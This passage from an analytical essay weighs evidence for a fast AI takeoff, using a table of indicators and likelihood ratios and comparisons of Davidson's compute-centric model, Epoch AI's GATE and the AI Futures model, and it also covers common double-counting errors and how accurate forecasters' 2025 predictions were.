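| Overall speed of AI progress | Mainly software on existing chips | About 1.9 times the old rate at Anthropic, with much of the evidence redacted | Three new models in a row each make the same gain in less time than the one before | Strong, because a fast takeoff is by definition a high overall speed |
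| Learning from little data and compute | A new kind of AI on existing chips | No published example | Broad adult-level ability from under a billion words and less than 10^24 FLOP, repeated by another group | Strong, because its owners could use chips that are already installed |
| Small-scale findings at large scale | Software on existing chips | Unclear, though most past gains depended on scale | New algorithms keep most of their advantage at 1,000 times the scale | Moderate, because a fixed stock of chips could then test far more ideas |
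| Returns to software research | Software on existing chips | High enough for an explosion in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations | Published compute figures show efficiency growing clearly faster than research effort | Moderate, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress |
| Research compute at a leading developer | Hardware and software | Rarely published, but OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year | Tenfold growth in one year | Moderate, because the developer could run many more experiments and train larger models |
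| AI chip sales | Hardware | Growing about 2.5-fold a year | Doubling every five months for three or four quarters | Weak, because sales grew sixfold in 2023 without a fast takeoff |
| Chip performance per dollar | Hardware | Growing about 49% a year | A fourfold rise in four quarters | Weak, because this would give only about 1.5 years of progress in one year |
| Decentralised training | Hardware | The largest internet run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute | A leading model trained at distant sites with ten times the capacity of the largest data centre, for under 10% more compute | Weak, because linking existing sites is a one-time gain |
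| Brain-equivalent compute | A new kind of AI on existing chips | About 10^15 FLOP/s, uncertain by orders of magnitude | A real cortical neuron learns a task that normally takes a large network, which would lower the estimate | Weak, because AI may not have to work the way the brain does |

Multiplying all nine ratios together would be a mistake, because the indicators may not be independent. Three weak readings with ratios of 1.3 each would have a combined ratio of about 2.2 if they were independent, but perhaps only about 1.3 if one spending boom had caused all three.

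### Davidson's compute-centric model

Another way to deal with overlap is to put the inputs into a single model, so that each affects the result only once. Tom Davidson did this in 2023 in his compute-centric model for Open Philanthropy. It starts from three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson then treats takeoff as a distance to cover at some speed. The distance runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the latter takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the former, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

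Davidson added complications to his model one at a time. If only human investment drives progress and effective compute grows about threefold a year, takeoff takes about 8 years. Including more of the factors that slow investment raises this to 12 years. Letting AI do a growing share of the research lowers it to 5, because software and chips then improve faster and a richer economy spends more on training. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, the median was about 3 years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

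Three years is too slow to count as a fast takeoff in the sense used here. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would normally take four years. Completing it in three means averaging 1.3 years of normal progress per year. A fast takeoff would have to complete it in about 16 months, and roughly a fifth of Davidson's runs were that quick.

That fifth is only a rough guide to the chance of a fast takeoff. Many of the quickest runs had a much shorter distance to cover, so they could finish without making three years of progress in one year. But progress in the model speeds up during a takeoff, so a three-year takeoff could still include one very fast year.

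On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes changing the settings in an online version of the model. Most changes moved the date of human-level AI without removing the acceleration. The acceleration disappeared if extra researchers working in parallel added almost nothing, or if AI labour could barely compensate for the things it couldn't replace. These two settings are close to the parameters p and ρ in the later work on software progress. The "conservative" settings also removed the acceleration, even after he reset those two to normal, and he couldn't tell why.

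The model also does not account for a new kind of AI that uses computation far more efficiently, because Davidson assumed that developers would improve and scale up existing methods. It leaves out data shortages and delays in putting finished systems to use. To allow for such gaps, he used his judgement to widen the range of his own forecast, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20, but kept the median at 3 years.

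### What GATE and the AI Futures model changed

In Davidson's model, investment grows faster once people realise how important AI is. Alexander reports that Davidson dated this to around 2034, which already looked far too late to Alexander when he reviewed the model in 2023.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, calculates investment instead of assuming when it will surge. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. If AI is about to become very useful, the planner invests more in it now. Expanding quickly costs extra, so the stock of chips can't jump at once. In the basic version, the planner knows how AI will develop, but users can add uncertainty about how much compute automation will take, which should make the planner invest more cautiously.

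GATE is more useful than Davidson's model for judging whether the economy would pay for a surge in hardware, but it doesn't help much with the main uncertainty about software. It treats algorithmic progress as a single number that applies equally at every scale. Evidence on whether small-scale results hold up in large runs therefore wouldn't directly change any of its inputs, although that is some of the most informative evidence researchers could get.

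Davidson's model and GATE both use brain-based estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI. The AI Futures model instead extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In the model's first stage, AI takes over coding. In the next, it acquires "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Once AI matches the best human researchers at this, it can improve itself without them.

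In the AI Futures model, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the last. In the fastest cases, better research taste is enough to cause this, because the AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than useful experiments become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden's model instead relies mainly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to train and run. The AI Futures model also lets the developer's compute supply grow during the takeoff.

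With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips or automates the rest of the economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. Davidson's 2023 model does include improvements in hardware and the economy, so neither model covers everything the other does.

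These forecasts change a lot from one version to the next. The December 2025 version moved the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence about AI. Less than a year later, Lifland moved his median date for AI that can take over all AI research from about 2030 to 2027. A model's output deserves little more weight than the judgements that went into it, but the model is still useful for identifying which judgements matter.

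Alexander suspects that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps without noticing, until a model gives a result that seems sensible to people at the time. He was less worried about this for takeoff speeds, because there was no generally accepted answer to match. Where forecasters do this, agreement between a model and an expert survey adds almost no evidence.

### Errors that are easy to miss

It is easiest to count one cause twice when a finding gets a lot of attention. Zvi describes both the AI Futures Project's new forecast and Paul Christiano's warnings of very rapid progress as reactions to METR's assessment. In November 2026, someone who treated all three as separate reasons to expect a fast takeoff would have risked counting the assessment more than once.

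Sometimes the shared cause is less obvious. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, rising chip sales and faster research may partly be two results of the same spending. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, but spending on staff and experiments could still have contributed. A useful check is whether the second reading would still surprise someone who knew about the first.

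An earlier date for AGI doesn't by itself show that takeoff will be faster, meaning that the steps just before or after AGI will take less time. The AI Futures Project says that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, and that newer data on compute and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In Davidson's model, an earlier date and a faster takeoff are connected, because AGI that takes less compute to train tends to come with a shorter takeoff. But the evidence for a fast takeoff is then the low compute requirement, and treating the early date as further evidence would count that requirement twice.

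A single measurement shows an indicator's level but not its trend, and people often confuse the two. Naam reports that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google with 80% success. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. If task length grows tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress. The figure inside OpenAI would be that far behind the benchmark estimate, but it could be rising just as fast.

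Naam's other finding is more relevant to takeoff. He says that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is some evidence against an acceleration, but it covers only four months at one company. Staff may also have given AI harder tasks as it improved, and Naam's figure depends on his own correction for unclear or impossible tasks.

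A benchmark is not much use for detecting acceleration once several recent models score close to the maximum, since even a large improvement can add only a few points. Company-reported figures may look impressive whether or not a takeoff is coming. Infobae reports that METR considered Anthropic's staff polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one employee isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Such a poll has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however large the reported gain. Figures that make a company's own product look worse, such as OpenAI's short task lengths, deserve more trust.

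Thresholds mean little if people set them after seeing the result. A common sign of this is that nobody mentioned the threshold before the figures came out, and the new reading only just passes it. Forecasts made in advance prevent this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of the kind of acceleration that followed at about 4%. METR's result therefore surprised them and gave them good reason to change their minds.

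Zvi changed his mind only slightly because he thought the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. That is reasonable for someone who had already taken their statements into account. The simplest protection against misreading new figures is to write down each indicator, its threshold and its likelihood ratio before the figures appear, including the ratio for a disappointing result.

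### How well forecasters have done

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a rough check on how much confidence such estimates deserve. It covers 421 people who made forecasts about a year ahead, for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Their median forecasts for AI benchmarks were good. They expected a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, and the result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the best model got 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for a test of fixing real software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Their forecasts were too low for a test of using ordinary computer programs (60% against 72.6%) and a set of cybersecurity challenges (62% against 82%).

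They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even from the right figure, tripling revenue in a year would have given only about $19 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

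An ordinary benchmark result can be 10 or even 20 percentage points away from a sensible forecast without much having changed. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later, so accuracy on these questions doesn't help much in deciding whose view of takeoff to trust.

The record also provides little evidence about the likelihood ratios, because the benchmark questions were mostly about how far existing trends would go in a year, whereas a fast takeoff would be a sharp break from them. One cautious adjustment is to use the square root of the combined ratio, which treats the evidence as half as strong on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, the combined ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.6, and the starting probability of 20% rises to 29% instead of 39%.
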